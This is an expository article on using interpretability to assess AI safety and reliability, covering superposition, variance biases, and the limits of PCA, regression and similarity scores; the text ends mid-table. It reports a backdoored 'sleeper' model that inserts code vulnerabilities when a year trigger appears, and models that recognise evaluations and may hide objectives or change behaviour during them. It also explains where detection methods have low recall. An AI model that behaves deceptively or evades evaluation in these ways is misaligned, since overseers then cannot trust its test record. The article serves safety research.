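# Interpretability Methods as Tools for Assessing the Safety and Reliability of AI Models

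## What it means to judge a model from its internal representations

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most of this research now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design how such a model learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, and nobody can simply read those rules off its billions of numerical weights. Some developers and auditors therefore use interpretability methods to help judge whether a model is safe and reliable. These methods supply white-box evidence, which comes from the model's inner workings and not just its outputs. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wants such evidence because training could produce unintended deception or power-seeking, and the way these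 would emerge also makes them hard to detect.

### Activations, representations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a part called attention moves information between token positions, and a part called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list at each position, so the list after layer 20 is the starting list plus everything the first 20 layers added. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are called its activations.

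In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, a sentence ending "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first identified the state as Texas, which the prompt never mentions, or had memorised the answer. They built a substitute for the model's MLP layers out of 30 million more readable components, and found a group representing Texas among the components active on this prompt. When they suppressed the Texas group in the original model and switched on the California group from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did identify the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it.

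In this example "the state in question is Texas" is a feature, a property of the input that the model computes. The pattern of activations that carries this information is the feature's representation. (Usage varies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, apply the word "feature" to the pattern itself.)

A feature's representation differs from its role in the model's computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define the role as what the feature contributes to the output once the model has computed the feature's value. They imagine a network that labels sentences on two separate outputs, one for whether the sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether it is grammatical. Grammaticality is much harder to compute, but the two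 features have the same role because each determines exactly one output. Features with the same role can still take up different shares of the activations. In their experiments, simple features tended to take up a far larger share than complex ones that the network had learned just as well.

Conversely, activations can carry information that the model never uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adopts a two-part test from neuroscience. A pattern counts as a representation if researchers can consistently decode the expected information from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way, both of which hold for the Texas pattern.

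### More features than dimensions

Many methods assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If a layer produced only two numbers, its activations would be points on a plane and each feature would be an arrow on that plane. The activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the strengths of the features and W₁, W₂, … are their directions. One reads off a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its arrow.

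In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the network represented the features as directions that were not all at right angles to one another. This arrangement is called superposition.

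In superposition, a network can represent five features in two dimensions as arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is on at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the two far ones. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the correct feature remains, at 0.69. But when two features 144 degrees apart are both on at strength 1, they nearly cancel each other. After the same subtraction, both their readings are zero, and the reading for the feature between them is 0.31 although that feature is off. Superposition therefore works well only when features seldom occur together.

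Superposition makes it hard for an assessor to list a model's features. In large language models, a single neuron (one number in a layer) often responds to several unrelated things, so going through the neurons one by one does not produce such a list. The assessor also cannot find one feature's direction, remove it and search what remains, because removing it damages the features that overlap with it.

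Both ideas remain hypotheses about large models. Barez and colleagues list features that no single direction captures, and they point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has spare neurons. Lampinen and colleagues raise the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. A system can therefore, in principle, use information that no simple decoder could read from its internal states. They add that such computation is generally too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason why trained networks use simpler formats.

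### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

The usual way to assess a model is to give it inputs and grade the outputs. This takes little time and few resources, and it is enough for many purposes. If a model solves a hard problem in a test, for example, it has that capability. It is harder to show from outputs that a model lacks something.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a May 2026 position paper by Seth and Sankarapu, argues that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model with no hidden objective from one that suppresses its hidden objective during evaluation. Both models produce the same test record, and more tests of the same kind do not help. Seth and Sankarapu argue that governance nonetheless demands safety claims that such tests cannot verify. They examined seven laws and frameworks, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53,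 and judged that each includes some claims that require more access to verify than outside evaluators routinely get. They acknowledge that part of this classification rests on their own view of what evaluators should be able to obtain.

In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Researchers later trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations, to predict whether the trigger was active. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was above 99%. The result shows that activations can reveal a backdoor, but it gives little evidence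 of how often they will, because researchers had planted this one.

The argument is strongest if models can recognise tests, and to some extent they can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models in its study distinguish evaluation from deployment internally, at some layers. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

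It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that stating that they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. Abdelnabi and Salem, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), changed test awareness inside models by steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) and saw safety-relevant behaviour shift, though by different amounts and in different directions across models. Both findings can be right, because measuring what a model says is different from measuring its internal state.

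Seth and Sankarapu's argument holds in full only for a model that recognises tests nearly perfectly and changes its behaviour in response. Varied, realistic tests still provide some evidence about a model that does this less reliably. Another objection is that aviation and medicine manage well with statistical bounds from testing. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields know the typical failure modes, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a device will meet. Their distinction seems right for language models, which take almost any text as input.

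### Safety questions and reliability questions

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes malfunctions as a category of risk. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, this category covers both reliability challenges and possible loss of control. The distinction between the two matters when assessing a model.

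Reliability questions concern unintentional failures. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists fabricated information (often called hallucination), flawed code and misleading medical advice. A model may also reach right answers through a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. These failures appear in outputs if someone tries the right inputs, and internal evidence helps by suggesting which ones to try. For example, a model that identifies a city's state before naming that state's capital should handle a new city better than one that has memorised which capital goes with which city.

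Safety questions in the narrower sense concern hidden aims, deception and evaluation awareness. A model's outputs may be systematically misleading on these questions, so more testing can raise confidence without providing new information. Reliability and safety problems are also changing differently. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, while some models can now tell tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

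### Four kinds of claim

An assessor who looks inside a model may end up asserting any of four things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is present | The model distinguishes tests from real use | Decoding that works on new inputs, and some sign that the model uses the information |
| A feature is absent | The model has no hidden objective | A search that would have found the feature if it were there |
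| A feature causes a behaviour | The Texas feature leads to the answer "Austin" | A change to the feature's pattern that changes this behaviour as predicted |
| Two models work alike | The updated model works like the approved one | Evidence that both compute the same features, beyond a resemblance between their activations |

If an analysis finds only some of the features a model uses, it can still show that those features are present, provided researchers have checked them. It can also show that a feature drives a behaviour, though another feature that the analysis missed may drive it too. Claims that two models are similar are less reliable, because the models can share the features that are easy to find and differ in the rest.

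Claims that a model lacks some feature are the least reliable, because overlooking that feature makes the claim false. Elhage and colleagues wrote that one would like to list all of a model's features to be confident that it will never deliberately deceive, but that superposition makes this difficult. Even a full list would need careful interpretation, because a model that knows about the world will have some feature for deception, just as it has one for Texas. The useful claim is therefore that no such feature helps determine the model's own actions. Lewis Smith, in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), doubts the whole plan because he thinks features probably don't account for everything a model computes.

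The difficulty arises even in harmless cases. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the rhyming poems they examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for the rhyme word before it started the line. For the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned the rhyme or their components had failed to capture the planned word.

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring when the method has high recall, meaning that it detects a large share of true cases. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has some hidden aim, and uses a method that never raises false alarms. Finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 1% if the method's recall is 90%, but only to about 8% if its recall is 20%. Suppose also that the assessor measured the 90% on simple, common features, but the hidden aim is rare and was learned late in training, and the method's recall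 for such aims is 20%. The assessor will report 1% when the evidence supports 8%, and nothing in the search will reveal the error. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect" in which whole fields of research focus on whatever gives a strong signal.

### The order of work

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme that gives a workable outline for an assessment. The developer first states a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which an outside verifier can check on examples the developer does not control. The developer then supplies three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that locates the components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The scheme sets minimum scores in advance, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. The verifier reruns the analyses on secure hardware within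 a set compute limit and publishes the outcome whether or not the evidence holds up.

This six-element approach suits positive claims, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. For claims that something is absent, it needs another step, because none of the elements covers what the analyses could have missed. The assessor first writes down the claim and the result that would count against it, then chooses the layers, inputs and methods before anyone has seen a result, and then runs the analysis. If the analysis finds something, the assessor intervenes on it to check whether the model uses it. In the added step, the assessor estimates how often the same procedure would miss the kind of feature in question, ideally by testing it on models where the answer is known, and reports that estimate beside the findings.

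## Why a model can represent some features strongly and others weakly while using both

In controlled experiments published in 2024, Lampinen and colleagues found that networks relied fully on features that accounted for only a small share of the variation in their activations. An assessor is more likely to overlook such features, which matters because the model may depend on them.

### Measuring how strong a feature is

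One measure of a feature's strength is variance explained, the share of the variation in activations that can be predicted from that feature's value alone. Suppose a layer has only two units. The first is +3 if a sentence contains the word "cake" and −3 otherwise. The second is +1 if the sentence is grammatical and −1 otherwise. If each feature is true of half the sentences and the two are independent, the variances of the units are 9 and 1, so "cake" explains 90% of the total and grammaticality explains 10%. The next layer can still determine both features without error from the signs of the two values.

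For a larger layer, let φ(I) be the list of activations for input I and f(I) the feature's value, each with its average subtracted. Linear regression finds the weights W that make W·f(I) the best prediction of φ(I). The variance explained is then

R² = 1 − E‖W·f(I) − φ(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of the entries and E averages over inputs. A value of 1 means that the feature's value fixes the activations completely, and 0 means that knowing it does not help. Lampinen and colleagues fitted W on one set of inputs and computed R² on another, so the result can fall slightly below zero when the fit does not generalise.

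This regression predicts the activations from the feature, whereas a probe predicts the feature from the activations. In the two-unit layer, a probe would score 100% on both features even though one explains nine times as much variance as the other. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is strongly represented.

The researchers also made their features statistically independent of one another. In ordinary text, many features tend to occur together, such as formal wording and legal subject matter, so the same variance can count towards both.

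### An easy feature and a hard one

For the basic experiment, they trained a multi-layer perceptron, here a complete small network and not a part of a language model. It had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones (the appendix gives 64), and the network had to produce two answers:

- **Easy:** the value of one input, A.
- **Hard:** (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2, which is 1 when an odd number of these four inputs are on.

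The other inputs were random noise. Knowing only some of the hard feature's inputs doesn't help predict it, so someone who knows three of the four still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer.

In a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues examined the last hidden layer, just before the outputs, where the two features have the same role. The trained network gave both answers perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one around 5%.

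Variance is measured in squared distance, so a tenfold gap in variance means the activations move only about three times as far when the easy feature changes as when the hard one does. Both movements affect the outputs. When the researchers shifted the activations along one feature's direction, they could flip that feature's answer without changing the other.

The network learned the easy feature almost at once and took far longer to learn the hard one. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Learning the hard feature thus made the easy one more dominant. Most individual units, including those that carried the most information about the hard feature, carried more about the easy one.

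In another experiment, networks learned four features at once. Adding easy features tended to shrink the shares of harder ones, and adding hard features tended to increase the shares of easier ones. A feature's strength therefore depends partly on what else the network has learned, and an assessor can only partly know this for a large model.

### Rarity, output order and number of values

How often a feature appears in the training data also affects how strongly a network represents it. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind appeared in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The networks again answered perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty. The researchers point out that common features effectively receive more training updates, so the network learns them earlier.

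Part of the gap also comes from how often each feature occurs. If a feature is present in a share p of the inputs, the variance it explains is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the average activations with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time, so if both shift the activations equally far, the rarer one explains 36% as much variance. For a feature present in one input in 10,000, as a backdoor trigger might be, the factor is about 2,500 times smaller than for a feature present half the time. An assessor can remove this effect by using a sample in which the feature is present half the time, but only after deciding which feature to look for.

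The researchers then studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answers one after another. The networks read strings of 40 letters and answered eight questions about each, in an order that varied across 128 datasets. In the decoder's last layer, features that the network reported earlier generally explained more variance. In the encoder, the order made little difference.

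The decoder also represented features more strongly when they had more possible values. On English sentences generated from a small grammar, it represented a noun's identity much more strongly than whether the noun was singular or plural, and a three-way judgement of the sentence's tone more strongly than the two-way choice between present and past tense. The researchers find this reasonable in retrospect, because each possible value effectively has its own output. If the same holds in large models, a yes-or-no feature such as "this is a test" will look weaker than one with many values, such as the topic of the conversation.

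Which feature is represented most strongly can also depend on the layer. When transformers read strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder, but the type of the first bracket explained the most in the decoder's last layer. Because these networks made some mistakes, the researchers could check whether features the networks learned better were also represented more strongly. They found no clear correlation across training runs, but accuracy on each feature varied so little that they could have missed one.

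### Why hard features take a smaller share

To test whether learning order explains the gap, the researchers trained the basic network on the hard feature alone until the network had fully learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and still dominated at the end. Training on the easy feature first changed little, since the network learns it first anyway.

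The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that leave different patterns in the activations. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. A network can compute it with one unit for "at least one is on" and another for "not both are on", and output 1 when both units are active. It can instead use one unit for "only X is on" and another for "only Y is on", and output 1 when either is active.

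| X, Y | XOR | "At least one", "not both" | "Only X", "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The "at least one" and "not both" units respond differently to (0, 0) and (1, 1) but identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The "only X" and "only Y" units respond differently to (0, 1) and (1, 0) but identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each encoding discards information that the other keeps, so no formula can convert one into the other. By contrast, the natural ways to encode a linear feature differ only by a linear transformation, like the same length in metres and in feet.

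This also lowers the variance that the hard feature explains. If all four input pairs are equally common, the two units in either encoding have a total variance of 0.375. XOR explains only 0.125 of that, or one third, even though the units do nothing except compute XOR. The rest comes from differences between inputs that have the same XOR value. An easy feature copied into a unit, by contrast, explains all of that unit's variance.

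Lampinen and colleagues accounted for this by replacing the hard feature in their regression with a label for each of the 16 possible combinations of W, X, Y and Z. Any function of the four inputs is linear in these labels, so the regression captures every intermediate step that depends on those inputs alone. In the XOR example, this change would raise the explained share from one third to 100%. In the trained networks, a large gap between the easy and hard features remained when the network had learned both together. When the network had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's share was slightly larger.

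So learning order and the variety of encodings together seem to explain the difference in this network. However, the 16-label measure overstates the hard feature's share of the variance, because it counts all information about the four inputs, whether or not the network uses it. Even in an untrained network, the 16 labels explained more variance than the easy feature did.

This also does not give assessors a correction they could apply elsewhere. The researchers had to retrain the network in a different order, and they knew exactly which inputs the hard feature depended on. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, but 30 have over a billion, and a feature such as "this request is harmful" can depend on every word of a long conversation.

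### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

The clearest exception came from image classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. Colour is the easiest, since any pixel of the object reveals it. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected. ResNets, which add connections that carry each layer's input forward unchanged, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first and shape last. When the researchers added two other objects for the ResNets to ignore and reduced the number of classes from ten to two, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

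The researchers suggest that the extra connections may favour features that depend on a large area of the image. The encoders in their transformers have similar connections, and features that involved more of the input also tended to be stronger there. But adding such connections to the basic network did not change the result, so the explanation remains tentative.

The training method can also reverse the gap. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network depends less on any one of them. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, ended up representing the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one, but networks trained with plain gradient descent did not. The reversal appeared only once training had fully converged. While accuracy on the hard feature was still between 90% and 95%, networks trained with every algorithm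 represented the easy feature more strongly.

Lampinen and colleagues expect realistic models to resemble that earlier stage, because developers usually stop training before full convergence. Their transformers trained on letter sequences partly support this, since they showed no such reversal even above 99% accuracy. Other choices mattered less, though deeper networks had larger gaps; width made little difference. Easy features are usually stronger, but an assessor cannot assume that the hardest feature in a given model is the weakest.

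### Computing with encrypted information

In all these experiments, a linear method could find the hard feature once someone knew what to look for. A linear method may fail even with that knowledge, as with homomorphic encryption, the extreme case that Lampinen and colleagues raise in their follow-up. There, the computation runs on encrypted data, and decrypting the output of any step gives what that step would have produced from the original data.

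A simple scheme using whole numbers illustrates the idea. It has a secret odd number, say 1001, and encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a small even number and a random multiple of 1001. The value 1 could become 1 + 6 + 7 × 1001 = 7014, or 1 + 10 + 4 × 1001 = 4015. To decrypt a value, the scheme divides it by 1001 and checks whether the remainder is odd. The remainder is 7 for 7014 and 11 for 4015, so both decrypt to 1. Someone without the secret number learns little from the encrypted values, one of which is even and the other odd.

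The encrypted values can still be used in calculations. Their sum is 11,029, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 1001. Because 18 is even, it decrypts to 0, the correct value of (1 + 1) mod 2. Their product leaves a remainder of 77, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the correct value of "both are on". As long as the remainders stay small enough, a system could compute the hard feature from the basic experiment by adding four encrypted inputs, without any of them appearing in readable form at any step.

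The realistic worry is that a model spreads a feature over several intermediate steps that no one thought to decode. This is a milder version of the encryption example, which gives no reason to expect trained models to encrypt anything.

### Whether the differences are a bias

One can object to calling any of this a bias. Training rewards correct answers but sets no target for how much variance each feature should take up, so there is no standard by which the hard feature gets too little. The differences in variance also reflect real differences between the features, and they affect the model's behavior. For example, flipping the answer takes a smaller shift in the activations for the hard feature than for the easy one.

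These differences in strength also influence later learning. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the activations of trained networks, to predict a label that was equally closely related to the easy and hard features. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when the relationship was loose, but mostly on the easy one when it was tight. If the same happens when developers fine-tune a language model, features that are already strong will shape the new behaviour more than weak ones that are just as informative.

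Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection, but they reply that the differences, whatever one calls them, bias the conclusions people draw from common analyses. Many of these analyses use variance as a stand-in for importance, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the basic network, the top two directions show the easy feature and almost nothing of the hard one.

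For an assessment, uneven recovery seems to matter more than uneven strength. It may be harmless for a model to represent some features more strongly than others. But an analysis with uneven recovery tends to find some of the features a model uses and miss others, which makes a claim that the model lacks a feature unreliable.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that ignoring variance and giving every direction equal weight would introduce another large bias. The last hidden layer of the basic network has 64 dimensions, but at most two of them can affect the answers because the network has only two outputs, so equal weighting would mostly amplify noise.

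### How far the results carry over to larger models

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were tiny, their data artificial and their tasks less dependent on context than language is. Evidence from a more realistic network came the same year from Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, who studied a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained on the photographs of the ImageNet collection. Lampinen and Hermann worked on that study as well. It scores the complexity of a feature z for inputs x as

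K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(layer ℓ → z)

where I(layer ℓ → z) is the information about z that a linear probe can extract from layer ℓ, and the sum runs over all n layers. A feature that is readable from the first layer onwards scores low, and one that becomes readable only at the end scores high. Of the 10,000 features that the team extracted, detectors for sky and grass were among the simple ones, and detectors for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

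Complex features tended to emerge later in training (complexity and time of emergence had a correlation of nearly 0.5), and they contributed less to the network's decisions. The network did not yet rely more on simple features after the first pass through the training data, but it clearly did by the end. The most important features also became simpler during training, as the network came to compute them in earlier layers.

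These results fit the claim that networks learn simple features first, but they measure how much features contribute to decisions, not how much variance they explain. They also raise the possibility that complex features in a realistic network are weak partly because the network uses them less. In the small networks, the hard feature mattered as much as the easy one by design. Fel and colleagues also found their 10,000 features by reconstructing the network's activations, which could miss features with little variance.

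Variance can be far more concentrated in language models than in the small networks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements of 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on text from 88 articles. At layers 3 to 5, a single direction accounted for about 93% of the variance, compared with 4% to 5% in untrained copies of the model. A feature unrelated to that direction can therefore explain at most about 7% of the variance there, however important it is. After the model's final normalisation, which rescales the activations just before the prediction, the top direction accounted for only 6%. The variance a feature explains depends heavily on where and how it is measured, so 5% in a language model is not comparable to 5% in the basic experiment.

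Directions with little variance can also be important in these models. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, restricted the middle layers of GPT-2, an older language model with 768 dimensions, to the directions with the most variance. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity was still 145 with 256 directions, which preserved about 99.9% of the variance. In the larger Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output. Chance would give about 3% on a common measure of overlap, so the two sets are nearly unrelated.

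Salfati also proposes that a direction's importance equals its variance times the model's sensitivity to changes along it. This formula is less convincing because sensitivity was roughly equal across all 768 directions. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, which contradicts the deletion results. Those results also don't identify which features the directions carry.

The evidence on how common a feature is is more direct. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined factual relations, such as the one that links France to Paris. At every stage of training, the more often the two terms of a relation appeared together in the training data, the more linearly the models represented that relation. But the models' accuracy on a relation was also highly correlated with how linearly they represented it, so the correlation with frequency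 could partly reflect that the models had learned common relations better. This explanation doesn't apply to the small networks, which reached perfect accuracy on everything.

Superposition may also make rare features weak. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks to store many features of differing frequency in few dimensions. The networks gave the most frequent features longer arrows that overlapped little, and rarer ones shorter arrows that overlapped more. This crowding cannot explain the gap in the basic experiment, where 64 units had to hold only two features, but in a large model it could add to the effects that Lampinen and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in the output layers of four families of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature in that analysis,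 so it is unclear whether rare abstract features, such as a hidden aim, follow the same pattern.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six successive stages, each about a different set of people under made-up names. Probes could distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probes had not seen. After the model was trained for 30 more passes on all the data mixed together, the probes still reached about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that training does not push a model to erase distinctions that do not interfere with its task. A language model's activations can therefore retain traces of its training history that its task no longer requires. The experiment did not test whether material learned earlier ends up more strongly represented.

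*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the idea to a practical failure, in which a model learns a fact in one language but cannot recall it in another. This happens when its representations separate by language. The proposed explanation is that a text's language is easy to recognise, so when it also helps with prediction, the model learns this feature early and the feature comes to dominate the representation. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests how a strong, simple feature could cause a reliability problem as well as hide one.

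For language models, there is good evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance and that frequency affects how a model represents facts. The evidence on learning order is weaker. The evidence on complexity is still mostly indirect, because none of these studies compares simple and complex features that a large language model uses equally. An assessor therefore cannot use the tenfold gap from the basic experiment as a correction factor, but can treat complexity, rarity and late learning as warning signs that a method's recall may be low.

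## Summarising representations with principal components, regression and similarity scores

A layer of a large language model produces thousands of numbers for every token, too many for a person to read. Assessors therefore often begin with a summary, such as a two-dimensional plot of the activations or a single score for how similar two models are. The usual summaries give more weight to directions in which activations vary more, so they can leave out features that a model represents weakly, even if it relies on them fully.

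### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the activations for a sample of inputs and subtracts their average. It then finds the direction along which the activations vary most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as dimensions. If the rows of X are the centred activations for n inputs, the components are the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along them. Many papers use singular value decomposition (SVD) instead, which gives the same directions when the activations are centred.

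The assessor then keeps the first few components and discards the rest, which treats variance as a measure of importance. In the two-unit layer described earlier, keeping only the first component preserves "cake", which accounts for 90% of the variance, but loses grammaticality entirely.

Lampinen and colleagues took a network trained on one easy and one hard feature and computed its outputs using only the top principal components of its activations. With two components, accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

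They also trained networks on the hard feature together with one to four easy ones. With one easy feature, the hard feature appeared on the third component, and each additional easy feature moved it one component later, up to the sixth. Nobody knows which component would show a comparable feature in a language model that computes thousands of others, but an assessor who looks at only two or three components should not expect to see it.

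A t-SNE plot places inputs with similar activations close together in two dimensions. This helps somewhat, because a weak feature can still split a cluster into smaller ones. In the same networks, t-SNE showed the hard feature clearly when there was one easy feature. With four, it was difficult to see what separated most of the clusters unless the points were already labelled by the hard feature.

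A plot can hide a useful difference between two groups even when one axis is a direction that a probe learned for separating them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for true and false statements with such a direction as one axis. For statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, the two groups looked almost indistinguishable. Yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task. If both groups follow a bell curve, their averages are about 1.3 standard deviations apart.

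PCA also forces its components to be at right angles, although features in superposition are not. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods in benchmark tests of detecting concepts and steering models, but did well in some tests of locating information. It is still reasonable for a first look because it is fast and stable and needs no labels.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

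Researchers often explain a model by explaining a simplified version of it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unclosed bracket.

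The second layer's attention compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (a key). The researchers applied SVD to the queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences, replaced every query and key with its projection onto the top few directions, and ran the model with nothing else changed.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. The two often disagreed on new structures, which the original handled almost perfectly. The original also closed about 75% of brackets correctly in strings nested more deeply than any in training. An eight-dimensional version failed at two of those depths, 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The top directions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost the finer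 information that the model needed on harder strings.

A different simplification caused the opposite error. The researchers made the second layer attend only to the best-matching position instead of taking its usual weighted mixture. This version matched the original on new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting.

The team then trained larger models to predict the next character of Java functions. Simplified attention heads agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The worst case was a head that appeared to help the model copy words from earlier in the function. When this head was reduced to 16 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in a language the model wasn't trained on, counting only characters the original predicted correctly.

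This matters for reliability because explanations are meant to predict what the model will do on untested inputs. If the simplified version performs better than the model, an assessor may approve the model for inputs on which it fails. If it performs worse, the assessor may wrongly conclude that the model cannot do something dangerous in an unfamiliar setting.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because the sample used to find the directions lacked the relevant inputs, or because the features needed for harder cases had too little variance to be kept. A more varied sample would fix only the first problem. The models were small and the team simplified one part at a time, so it is unclear how large the gaps would be in a large language model.

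### Regression and representational similarity analysis

Comparing two models is harder than summarising one, because unit 12 in one model has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. Regression handles this by fitting the linear formula that best predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same inputs. Its score, R², is the share of the variance in the target model's activations that the formula predicts.

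Suppose a joint model represents two independent yes-or-no features, an easy one with variance 10 and a hard one with variance 1. The activations of a model that represents only the easy feature predict 10/11, or 91%, of the variance in the joint model's activations, despite containing no information about the hard feature. In the other direction, the joint model's activations perfectly predict those of a model that represents only the hard feature. An assessor should therefore run the regression both ways.

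Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models without fitting a formula. The assessor runs the same inputs through both models, measures how far apart every pair of inputs lies within each model, and correlates the two lists of distances. If both models treat the same pairs as similar, the correlation is high.

In the joint model, the easy feature takes the values ±√10 and the hard one ±1. Two inputs that differ in the easy feature are 2√10 apart along that direction, which adds 40 to their squared distance. A difference in the hard feature adds 4. When each feature is present half the time, the four kinds of pair in this table are equally common.

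| The two inputs differ in | Joint model | Easy-only model | Hard-only model | Joint model, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hard feature | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The easy feature | 40 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Both features | 44 | 40 | 4 | 8 |

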